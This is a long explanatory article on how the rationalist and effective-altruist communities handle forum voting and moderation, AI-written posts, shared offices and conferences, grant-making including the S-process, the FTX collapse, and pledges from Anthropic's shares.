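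*The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced an experimental EA Forum home page of posts that could change how an impartial altruist spends money or time. Toby Tremlett, who works on the forum, was choosing the posts alone at first, and expected moderators to add about six a week. He thought he would probably leave out some posts he admires, such as a motivational essay by a long-standing member. As a guard against his own blind spots, the page also includes nearly every post with over 100 karma, apart from community posts, announcements and similar categories. One reader objected that this would bring still more attention to popular posts and create an echo chamber.

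LessWrong's yearly review corrects some of the hasty judgments made on the front page. Each winter since the end of 2019, users have nominated posts from the previous calendar year, written reviews of them and then voted. Each voter has a limited number of points, and strong votes use up disproportionately more of them. The team published the winners of the first review as a set of printed books. By the time of the vote, a voter may know whether a prediction came true or whether anyone still uses an idea, which no one could know in a post's first hour. But most voters are people who have stayed on the site, so the review is better at catching passing fashions than errors the whole community shares.

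### Do weighted votes entrench insiders?

Critics on the EA Forum say that weighted voting rewards people for agreeing with those who already have karma. One critic, writing in *Revisiting the karma system*, had a strong vote worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen top-level posts and considered that far too much. A contributor to *Please don't vote brigade* argued that the system confuses popularity on one forum with expertise. For example, an epidemiologist who joins to correct a post about vaccines starts with a vote worth 1 point.

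Karma also rewards volume. Someone who writes 1,000 comments that earn 5 points each has 5,000 karma and a strong vote of 8, while someone who writes a single excellent post that earns 200 points has a strong vote of 3.

Defenders of scaled voting reply that the alternative is worse, because on most websites newcomers can outnumber the regulars when a discussion becomes popular, and fake accounts are easy to create. In *Poll*, an EA Forum thread from April 2025, Tremlett wrote that scaled voting helped make moderation sustainable, and that he usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero. But he helps run the forum, so his agreement may only show that voters and staff have similar tastes.

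Some arithmetic also supports the defenders. Suppose half of users have a strong vote worth 1, a quarter have one worth 2, an eighth have one worth 3, and so on. The average strong vote is then worth only 2. If everyone votes equally often, the most powerful 0.8% of users, with votes worth 8 or more, hold about 3.5% of the total. If veterans are more active, so that people vote in proportion to their strength, that share rises to about 11%. This distribution is an assumption, but under any similar one, a small clique could not control the score of a post with hundreds of voters.

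Voting works differently in small discussions. In Habryka (2025), *Banning Said Achmiz*, the head of LessWrong says he believes that by about the third reply in a comment argument, nearly everyone still voting is either a moderator or one of a few very active users. Their votes count for more, so they can make a comment look widely admired or despised. He has not checked this against the voting records, which even administrators normally leave alone, but he helped design the system, and his account is close to what its critics fear.

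Weighted votes therefore probably do little harm to the ranking of popular posts but much more harm in long arguments, where a newcomer tries to work out what the community thinks. Either site could test this without revealing how anyone voted, by recalculating old scores with every vote worth 1 and checking which posts and comments change rank.

### Who decides

Habryka calls his authority over LessWrong a "unilateral dictatorship". He traces it to a vote in which users chose between closing the old site and moving to the new one with him in charge. A user who disagrees with him can complain publicly or leave. They can also try to persuade Yudkowsky to appoint someone else, or persuade the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, to dismiss him.

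Habryka considered appointing independent judges for serious cases. He decided against it because he thought people on panels rarely have much at stake and often prefer a defensible decision to a good one. He would rather let users argue with the person responsible. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism run the EA Forum with a team of moderators.

LessWrong's best-known act of moderation happened under an earlier system. In July 2010 a user named Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. The threat would be meant to influence people in the present who could foresee it. Anyone who had never heard of the idea would be safe, so explaining it would put readers in danger. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the monster that kills whoever looks at it.

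Yudkowsky reprimanded Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later said he had not thought the argument worked. He was shocked that someone who believed they had found an idea that could get people tortured would publish it, and he worried that somebody might find a version that did work. A few readers were distressed, and deleting one post to spare them seemed a small loss.

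But the argument has obvious weaknesses. Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change what they did, and anyone who firmly ignores such threats gives it no reason to make them. It is also just as easy to imagine a machine that punishes those who *did* help. While the ban lasted, nobody could point out these weaknesses on the site where frightened readers were most likely to look. The ban also convinced outsiders that rationalists believed in the basilisk and made the idea famous, and Yudkowsky later accepted that deleting the post had backfired.

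### The ban of Said Achmiz

A more recent dispute was about how Said Achmiz commented on LessWrong. He had been commenting there for years, often asking authors to define a word or give an example, and had helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site. In 2025 Habryka banned him for three years, after spending, by his own estimate, a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented.

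Habryka complained that the questions looked innocent but implied that the author was careless or dishonest. Answering one took perhaps five times as long as asking it. If an author replied at length, Achmiz would dismiss the reply and ask for more. If the author gave up, readers might conclude that there was no answer. Achmiz had argued openly that authors always owe a response to such requests, and that people without time for commenters should not post on a discussion forum. Habryka believed that this had driven writers away.

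The moderators had tried milder measures. In 2023 Achmiz quarrelled with Duncan Sabien, who had published a code of rationalist discourse that year. In *Moderation notes re recent Said/Duncan threads*, the moderators suspended both until they could negotiate terms, and described them as the two users who had drawn the most complaints. The post received 560 comments. The moderators then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months.

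Achmiz replied to the ban that he had not failed to understand anything. He said that he disagreed with the moderators about how a forum should work, and that they were presenting this disagreement as an inability to learn. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a long critique from May 2026, argues that the decision contradicts LessWrong's stated values. Its author wants a critic like Achmiz nearby when in danger of self-deception, and suspects that people who cannot explain an idea to him do not understand it. Others asked why a ban was necessary when readers could downvote him and authors could block him from their own posts.

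Habryka replied that Achmiz had called for others to think less of authors who blocked him, and had resumed doing so some months after his temporary limit ended. Many authors won't use the tool if it damages their reputation. This is the most persuasive part of the case for the ban, because anyone can check what Achmiz wrote. The claim that he drove writers away is harder to assess, since it relies on Habryka's conversations with users, and people who left because of harsh critics are easier to notice than those who improved a draft because they expected harsh criticism.

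Habryka accepted that Achmiz had helped stop LessWrong from becoming a place where people only congratulate each other. He worried more that it would become a place where nobody risks a new idea because someone will sneer at it.

### Text written by AI

Since 2025, moderators have also had to deal with posts written by language models. LessWrong introduced its first policy on such posts on 24 March 2025. Authors could use AI, but they had to add significant value to its output and avoid the typical AI-assistant style. One commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* asked why a good post should need any human contribution. Another replied that people who cannot write well usually cannot judge writing well either, and that the AI-written submissions LessWrong received were much worse than average.

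The moderators later admitted that the policy had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. In *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer who read the rejected posts to learn the site's standards was surprised by how many of them the moderators had rejected for suspected AI use.

In 2026 LessWrong replaced the policy with a stricter rule for everyone. Authors must put text from a language model in a separate block labelled with the model's name. Light corrections by a model are allowed, but wording borrowed from it counts as its output. Software scans the rest of each post and rejects the post if that text looks too much like AI writing, even when the author is a veteran user.

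The moderators argue that readers take a post as testimony. When an author writes "I was surprised by this", readers assume that the author was surprised and could explain why. If a model wrote the sentence, perhaps nobody was surprised, and an author who is challenged may discover that they don't believe what they published. Some users objected that the rule treats careful collaboration with a model the same as junk. One of them had been dictating a long series of posts and having a model tidy the transcripts, and was dismayed at the thought of labelling them all. After rereading the transcripts, this user found them nearly useless and began rewriting them by hand.

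The EA Forum labels posts with the amount of AI writing they contain. In May 2026 it asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some who had barely used it added needless disclaimers, while others claimed to have thoroughly edited text that they had clearly generated with it. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), software has scanned and labelled each post since July. Authors may still publish posts containing AI writing, but moderators move poor ones off the front page, usually including those written entirely by AI.

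The forum's moderators had found the detector remarkably accurate when they used it privately. But one user reported that it had rated a post "more than 90% human-written" when he had written only the first sentence. Mistaking human writing for AI writing would be more serious on LessWrong, where it can block an honest writer's post. LessWrong's moderators have offered to check borderline drafts before publication, which again most helps writers who already know whom to ask.

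## Shared houses, meetups and conferences

Forum votes show whether readers liked a post, but employers and funders also want to know whether its author finishes projects, treats colleagues decently and tells the truth. People in these communities mostly learn this by spending time together. At dinners, conferences and shared offices, they also hear news that nobody would post and meet people who hire or give grants.

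The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, is a good place to hear news from inside AI labs. A few hundred researchers, lab executives, activists, funders and politicians attended in October 2026, mostly under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes a friend at a major AI lab who had just heard a rival's plan for keeping its systems under control and was somewhat disappointed that it was basically the same as their own lab's. By this account, every lab had a plan for the next 14 months, but none had a reasonable one for after that. A company is unlikely to publish such an admission, but outsiders cannot check it because they don't know whom to ask.

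A 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how much these meetings matter. Open Philanthropy asked roughly 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising to name the four things that had helped them most. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, about 90 named university groups and 70 named EA conferences, compared with 45 for Yudkowsky's writing and 40 for the rest of LessWrong. The careers service 80,000 Hours came first, with 125. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy cautioned that the survey was a poor way to detect harm because it reached people whom these things had helped. For example, it would miss anyone who went to one conference and never came back.

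### Meetups, houses and a winter ceremony

The easiest way to join these communities is to attend a local meetup. Every autumn Scott Alexander asks readers of his blog to host one, and volunteers hold them in well over a hundred cities, usually in a park, a café or somebody's home. Anyone can come, and hosts pay for little more than snacks. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a similar gathering, a picnic where people from AI start-ups, big technology companies, research charities and activist groups discussed how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

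Many rationalists celebrate the winter solstice in December. Raymond Arnold held the first ceremony in New York in 2011, modelled on a religious service but without God. People sing together and listen to speeches while the organisers gradually put out the lights. After a moment of darkness, the organisers light them again and the songs become more hopeful. The Bay Area ceremony draws several hundred people.

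Some participants also live together. Sharing a large house makes Berkeley's rents easier to afford, and housemates can test ideas over dinner or put up a visitor who is looking for work. In 2018 the effective altruist Greg Colbourn bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a cheaper seaside town in northern England, for £130,000. He offered free board and lodging to people working on EA projects. Residents could live on very little, but the organisation that housed them also judged their work.

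### Who gets into the conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series, whose largest events attract more than a thousand people. Attendees spend much of their time in short one-to-one meetings booked in advance, so a student might meet a grant-maker and a possible employer in the same morning. *Upcoming conferences*, a calendar from 2025, listed EA Global in London and New York, and conferences in the related EAGx series in the Nordic countries, Prague, Nigeria and Berlin.

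CEA's staff decide who may attend EA Global. CEA has said that people who donate while working in all kinds of jobs have historically been the "lifeblood" of effective altruism, but that EA Global is mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. A nurse who donates a tenth of her salary might therefore be a model effective altruist but a poor fit for the conference. EAGx has broader admission standards and serves about twice as many people.

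Applicants don't need to know much about EA's principles if they reason well about a clear plan, or explain what they are unsure of and which options they are considering. CEA's staff have been reluctant to say much more in public. Vague criteria are harder to game, but they leave rejected applicants unsure why they were turned down. *my personal story of rejection from ea global* reproduces an applicant's whole correspondence with CEA, which turned them down three times, so that readers can compare the application with the result. Another person, who had written long and personal applications to four programmes, told CEA that its unsigned form letters felt like a judgment on an applicant's values "even when it is not".

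Any conference with limited space has to turn people away. Rejection hurts more in a movement with no formal membership, because a letter from CEA is the closest thing to an official decision on whether someone belongs.

### A newcomer's route to a Berkeley office

A student who starts at a local group might go on to an EAGx conference, hear about a training programme there and move to Berkeley for a few months. In February 2023 a visitor interviewed people in the Berkeley community, including several recent arrivals, and retold their experiences under Shakespearean pseudonyms. "Romeo", a graduate who had come for an AI safety programme, felt in his first week that he was finally coming home, because the people around him took the possible end of the world seriously.

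"Valentine" ran into "Rosaline", an established professional, who seemed to like him and invited him to an after-hours party at an office. He hadn't known such parties existed. Several well-known alignment researchers there gave him ideas that he thought might help his research. The episode reminded him of a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next event, and he wondered whether he should talk to people like Rosaline more often.

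Valentine got this useful introduction by luck, and someone equally able who didn't meet Rosaline that day would never have heard of the party. Newcomers who know this have a reason to worry about the impression they make. "Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoided asking basic questions in case potential mentors decided he was stupid, even though he was there to learn. He had softened this view by the time the interviews appeared. The stories come from only about ten people, and the interviewer picked some of the stories because they were surprising, so they cannot show how common such experiences are.

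### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone opened the best-documented of these offices, now closed, in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. Over a hundred people had more or less permanent access, and between 500 and 600 used it at some point. Rent was $70,000 a month, about 50% more than necessary, because the team had started in a flexible WeWork space and was slow to leave. Food and drink cost another $35,000 a month and contractors $5,000, bringing the total to roughly $1,100 a month per regular user, excluding staff time.

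Lightcone's team chose whom to admit. Ben Pace, who ran the office with Oliver Habryka, wrote that they let in people whose work on existential risk they respected, and people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, such as those with widely read research or large grants. They kept out anyone who had broken important norms, such as by lying or committing sexual assault, and anyone likely to repel others, such as by lacking basic social skills.

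In the final year, Pace decided whom to admit mainly by their good standing. He had come to distrust this criterion, because many people got in on it who had done no great work that he knew of and did not seem to him to care about ethics. One of the organisers later guessed that Sam Bankman-Fried would have got a desk if he had asked for one in his early days as a trader. Habryka, by contrast, had felt strong pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward, and thought that giving in to it was "probably a terrible mistake".

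The office closed in March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed. Habryka said it was worth running only if the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer believed that. He thought people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had probably sped up the technology they feared. He also suspected that much "alignment research" mainly made the field look respectable. Several promising researchers had told him they thought more clearly once they got away from Berkeley.

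Pace complained that the office itself had produced few new projects, except between people who already had a long history together, which undermines the usual argument for putting people in one building. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One regular told him that they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or was trying to find out what earned rewards, because both kinds of newcomer asked the same questions.

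Neither man measured what the people in the office produced. Habryka had written down many of his doubts the month before the FTX collapse, which strengthened them. He also suspected himself of disliking change and finding clever reasons to justify that dislike. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three resident organisations and 13 other people, and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. But the two men had built the office and knew its users well, and they gave up a popular project because of these doubts.

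### Lighthaven

Lightcone had already bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet. A reader later asked why Lightcone was raising money for what looked like a more expensive version of an office it had found possibly harmful. Lightcone replied that it charges for most things at Lighthaven, which makes relations with users less "weird and sycophantic". Lighthaven mainly hosts programmes and conferences, many for neighbouring communities, and only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, have a permanent place there.

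Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* counts more than 35 programmes and large events in a year. In 2025 the campus cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million, so donors had to find the remaining $400,000. (Effective altruists in Britain had tried something grander. In 2022 the charity that then housed CEA bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million as a conference venue, and later put it up for sale.)

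Lightcone organises a few of Lighthaven's events itself. LessOnline, its 2025 festival for bloggers, drew more than 600 people and made a small profit. That November, 41 writers paid to live on the campus for Inkhaven, a residency that required them to publish a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, and Lightcone reports that these averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the rest. Eleven of the month's top 20 posts came from Inkhaven, which made an Inkhaven post about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20. A month of company and deadlines evidently produced a lot of writing that the site's readers liked, although some of the residents would have written well at home, and they could vote for each other's posts.

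Outside visitors have had mixed reactions. In *Call Them Rationalists*, a fiction writer staying at Inkhaven who does not consider himself a rationalist called Lighthaven "a strange place". He was more troubled by a 2015 article that seemed to him to make fun of rationalists. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), an openly hostile account of an evening at the campus, describes soft-handed people enjoying a world they had made for themselves.

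### Rationalists and professionals in one office

By 2026 the shared offices had a new problem, because AI safety was attracting mid-career people from government, consulting and charities who had never read the Sequences. In August a rationalist who writes as jenn described the result at one local office in *ai safety acculturation is neglected*. At a session for discussing feelings about AI, some people said they were terrified that everyone they loved might be dead in ten years, while others said they were inspired by the talented people in the room. At a policy discussion, most people could not take seriously the question of who should own property in space.

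jenn proposed interviewing one regular over lunch about why they cared about AI and what they had worked on. Rationalists could teach short sessions on techniques such as double crux, and answer questions about their odder beliefs without getting angry. jenn struggled to think of what the professionals could teach in return, since so much of their skill is tacit, and suggested that they tell stories from their careers. A reader from an international organisation had a more practical idea, which was to take a real policy proposal and have people from different backgrounds work out how it would fare inside an institution.

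Other readers were less sure that the professionals' knowledge was hard to put into words. A retiring US Army officer pointed out that military planners already separate facts from assumptions, and that a good staff says how it will check each assumption. The army has written this practice down, and its purpose is close to that of double crux.

Some thought the two groups should spend less time together. A British policy professional warned that officials who could deliver a policy might be put off by seeing how different its supporters were. Another reader recalled that when LISA, London's main shared office for AI safety, rented space from WeWork, its organisers received constant complaints about people going barefoot and napping on the shared sofas. This reader suggested giving each group its own rooms, having visitors follow the local customs, and setting aside a day for mixing. That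 seems kinder than asking people to act a part all week, but it would also reduce the chance encounters that shared offices are supposed to provide.

jenn suspected that the real source of tension was rationalists' control over much of the money for work on catastrophic risks, which better manners would not change. Professionals may learn to say what funders want to hear without believing it. jenn had seen something similar in animal welfare, where campaigners adopted effective altruists' ideas once it became clear who had the money, and some resented it.

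### When friends are also colleagues

Someone in Berkeley may work, live and spend weekends with the same people. One visitor who had stayed for up to six weeks at a time reported that at almost every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office as the visitor. The visitor had not found this while doing similar work in Boston, Oxford or Washington.

Such closeness makes criticism risky. "Taurus", another 2023 interviewee, had doubts about Anthropic's deal for computing power from Google but didn't raise them with friends at the company. He feared they would wonder whether he was on their side, and he thought he might apply for a job there himself. "Thurio" believed that the managers at his old employer had been terrible, but told people who asked that they were somewhat below average, because he doubted he could find equally useful work outside the community.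 "Jupiter" avoided discussing whether romances between colleagues led to favouritism, since he might be talking to someone involved. People with complaints of abuse have to weigh the same risks, and they have more at stake.

These ties also affect funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds much work on existential risk, relies on a panel of recommenders to advise on grants and bars them from judging organisations to which they are too close. About half of them have typically had to recuse themselves when Lightcone Infrastructure applied, which Lightcone attributes to its staff being friends with many of the people the fund recruits. The rule guards against favouritism, but it also excludes many of those who know the applicant best, and Lightcone believes that it gets less money as a result.

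A member can lose more by leaving the community than by speaking up within it. "Fang" wanted to ask honestly whether effective altruism was bad for the world, but most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it, and he expected them to drift away if he took up unrelated work. He noticed that this made him flinch from the question, so he started trying to make friends outside the movement.

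## How grants and career advice direct people's work

Funders and careers advisers in these communities do much of what managers do in a company, although they cannot order anyone to work on AI. A funder can offer someone a salary for doing it, and an adviser can persuade a biology student that it matters more than the doctorate they had planned. A small number of grant-makers pay for most of the advice and training and many of the jobs, so their judgement affects what a large part of the field does every day.

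### From a student group to a job

A typical route into AI safety starts when a student joins a university group for effective altruism or AI safety. The group's organiser may receive support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds scholarships, fellowships and career changes.

Many groups offer a reading course. The usual format dates from 2021, when the researcher Richard Ngo wrote a syllabus for a student group in Cambridge. For about two months, participants read for a few hours a week and discuss the texts in small groups with someone who knows the material. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022, has since taught thousands of people in a similar way. The courses are cheap and open to people far from Berkeley or Oxford, and organisers can see who keeps attending.

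80,000 Hours advises people on which problem to work on, comparing problems by their scale, how few people are working on them and how easy they are to solve. It publishes guides, lists vacancies on a job board and offers free one-to-one calls. More than 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their career plans because of its work. Some of them would probably have ended up in the same jobs anyway, but 80,000 Hours ranked first in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, ahead of university groups. Its advice isn't binding, but when it made AI its main focus in 2025, students who wanted to work on malaria had more reason to look elsewhere.

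Fellowships are much more selective. MATS, the best known, pairs each participant with an established researcher for about ten weeks. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-written reference page, reports that MATS takes more than 100 participants a year and that 78% of former participants work on alignment. Anthropic's own fellowship pays $2,100 a week and, according to the same page, leads to a full-time job for over 40% of fellows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes one programme as nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits about 4% of applicants. People admitted to such selective programmes had often already chosen the field, so their later jobs are weak evidence of the fellowship's effect.

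Estimates of the cost of bringing one person into the field are imprecise. Longterm Wiki's estimate is $5,000 to $40,000. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.04 million for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. At that cost per person, the grant should pay for between 26 and 207 career changes, a range so wide that it is hard for a funder to judge whether the course was good value.

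Someone who finishes a fellowship without a job can apply for a grant to keep working independently. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. A grant may give them six months to produce work that an employer will notice. A commenter on abrahamrowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) estimated that each job in effective altruism attracts 30 to 300 applicants, and that probably thousands of well-qualified people have not found such a job.

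Many of the jobs are at AI companies. Transformer explains that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university can afford, and companies keep their best models closed to outsiders. A charity may therefore pay to train a student who ends up working at one of the companies that originally worried them.

The AI safety field is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other work. Technical work had doubled from 300 since 2022, and the rest had grown fivefold from 100. A reader thought the total significantly too low because it left out dozens of organisations, and McAleese agreed to add some. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that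 519,000 people in the United States alone were developing AI in March 2026. That is more than 200 for each safety worker, even if the true number of safety workers is twice McAleese's estimate. A funder who pays for 100 new posts would enlarge a field of 1,100 by almost a tenth.

### Who pays

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants and donors, gives rough figures for the main philanthropic funders in 2025 and 2026.

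| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
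| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Four smaller funders, including the LTFF | About $19 million | About $23 million | Various donors |

The LTFF gives only about $3 million a year, less than it once did. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of total AI safety funding in 2025 and should supply 56% in 2026. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of each supplier's share, so a single supplier scores 1 and ten equal suppliers score 0.1. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. AI safety funding scores about 0.54 for 2025 and 0.37 for 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders in the first year and fewer than three in the second. These figures are approximate because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and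 the table leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams.

The growth in funding is recent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (work to enlarge the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving has also looked for other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. Up to four-fifths of the total still came from Good Ventures, the foundation of one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna.

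Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects to how Coefficient divides this money. By its count, nearly $490 million of about $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, and some $150 million to global health. It also argues that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, but most of a company's market value is not money for making its products safe. Coefficient also still funds work to help the poor, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. The article's complaint that the money supports a community of insiders is more persuasive, because Coefficient helps fund student groups, courses and fellowships as well as many of the organisations that hire their graduates.

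Funders influence research most directly by announcing what they want to fund. A Coefficient Giving call for proposals on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, listed eligible subjects such as policy, law and international coordination, and typically offered projects $200,000 to $2 million a year. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to build benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. The following year, 68% of its $28 million in recorded technical safety grants went to benchmarks and other evaluations, according to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. Nobody told researchers to leave other subjects, and some of those who worked on evaluations may have wanted to do so anyway.

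Most of Coefficient's grants come from its own searches, which is one reason people in the field value being known to its staff. Its 226 public AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Manifund, a website where individual "regrantors" make their own funding decisions in public, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. Small funders can therefore support many unknown people without much effect on total funding.

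### How the S-process divides money

Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It made 89 grants in 2025 and chooses them by an unusual method called the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". The method lets a donor rely on several advisers without making them agree:

1. Organisations apply, and SFF assembles a panel of recommenders.
2. Each recommender estimates, for every applicant, how much good the next dollar would do. The first dollar might pay for an essential researcher and the millionth for nicer chairs, so the value usually falls as an applicant receives more.
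3. The recommenders compare their estimates, discuss them and revise them.
4. The donor decides how much to trust each recommender. In the simplest case, each controls an equal share of the budget.
5. A computer gives the recommenders small sums in turn. Each sum goes to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, taking into account everything the applicant has already received from the others.
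6. The donor looks at the result and makes the final decision.

Suppose Nadia and Tom each control $80,000. They score the value of the first dollar to three applicants as follows.

| | Research lab | Policy group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Tom | 7 | 9 | 3 |

To keep the arithmetic easy, every score falls by one point for each $10,000 the applicant receives from either of them. The computer gives out $10,000 at a time, starting with Nadia.

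| Round | Nadia's $10,000 | Tom's $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab (10) | Policy group (9) |
| 2 | Lab (9) | Policy group (8) |
| 3 | Lab (8) | Policy group (7) |
| 4 | Lab (7) | Policy group (6) |
| 5 | Lab (6) | Policy group (5) |
| 6 | Course (5.5) | Policy group (4) |
| 7 | Lab (5) | Policy group (3) |
| 8 | Course (4.5) | Policy group (2) |

The lab ends up with $60,000, the policy group with $80,000 and the course with $20,000. Tom thinks well of the lab and would have given it $30,000 of his $80,000 if he had been the only funder. But Nadia's money has already met the lab's most urgent needs, so he can give all of his to the policy group.

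The policy group receives the most money, although Nadia considers it worthless. If the computer had averaged the two sets of scores and spent the money wherever the average was highest, the lab would have got $70,000, the policy group $60,000 and the course $30,000. The S-process favours projects that one person loves over ones everybody finds acceptable. This is useful in a field where nobody knows which ideas will work, since committees tend to reject strange proposals. But it also lets one mistaken enthusiast fund a bad project. If Nadia expects Tom to support the lab, she can also understate her opinion of it and save her money for the course. Discussing the scores openly makes this harder but not impossible.

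In the same example, if Nadia may not judge the lab because she is a friend of its director, the lab gets only Tom's $30,000, half as much as before. Nadia gives the course $60,000, sees no value in giving it more, and leaves $20,000 of her budget unspent. Lightcone believes it loses money in this way when its friends on the panel withdraw.

In 2026 Lightcone's Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a second fund that uses the S-process. It is meant to take less of everybody's time and to run four rounds a year.

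### FTX and the danger of one donor

In 2012 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, had lunch with the philosopher William MacAskill, who was encouraging people to "earn to give", that is, to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried went to work as a trader, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became rich enough to fund longtermist projects on a scale rivalling Open Philanthropy's. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account, describes the lunch early in its case against effective altruism.

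Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and William MacAskill was an adviser. The fund also gave about a hundred people their own budgets to distribute. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

According to abrahamrowe, who drafted a warning six months before FTX collapsed but never published it, grantmaking standards had slipped, and getting a project funded "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". A reply pointed out that this could only have been true of some causes, since the Future Fund paid for long-term projects and charities working on poverty or farm animals still had large funding gaps.

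FTX ran out of money in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the 10th, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Anyone who had hired staff or left a job because of a promised grant had to find another funder quickly.

Recipients risked having to return money they had already spent. When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can demand the return of some earlier payments, even from people who knew nothing of any fraud. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, said it would return $1.25 million. The estate also sought nearly $5 million from Lightcone and the rationality charity CFAR.

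Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants while it reconsidered its standards, and invited some of the stranded grantees to apply. Effective Ventures later decided to let its projects become independent charities, so that a claim against one would no longer threaten the rest. In 2026, Jacobin reports, Manifund caused "considerable uproar" by giving an administrative job to Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm and admitted fraud.

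The field was no less dependent on a single donor after these changes. Bankman-Fried's failure in 2022 left Moskovitz and Tuna providing most of the money, so losing them in 2025 would have done even more damage than losing him did. They are unlikely to fail in the same way, but they could still change their minds about what to fund.

### The money from Anthropic's shares

The most likely new source of money on this scale is Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes what the company, its staff and its founders have set aside or pledged. The approximate amounts below are based on the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

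| Source | Value | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | Many cannot sell or give most shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match on those pledges | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding; up to a year before they can sell everything |

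The first three come to about $144 billion. The news site TechCrunch estimated that the same shares had been worth $156 billion four days earlier, and their value could easily fall much further.

Anthropic's donation match gives employees unusual influence. The company adds three shares for every share a long-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates, so an early engineer who gives away $1 million can direct $4 million. About half of the staff take part. Weinberg reported before the listing, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, that other shareholders bear the cost.

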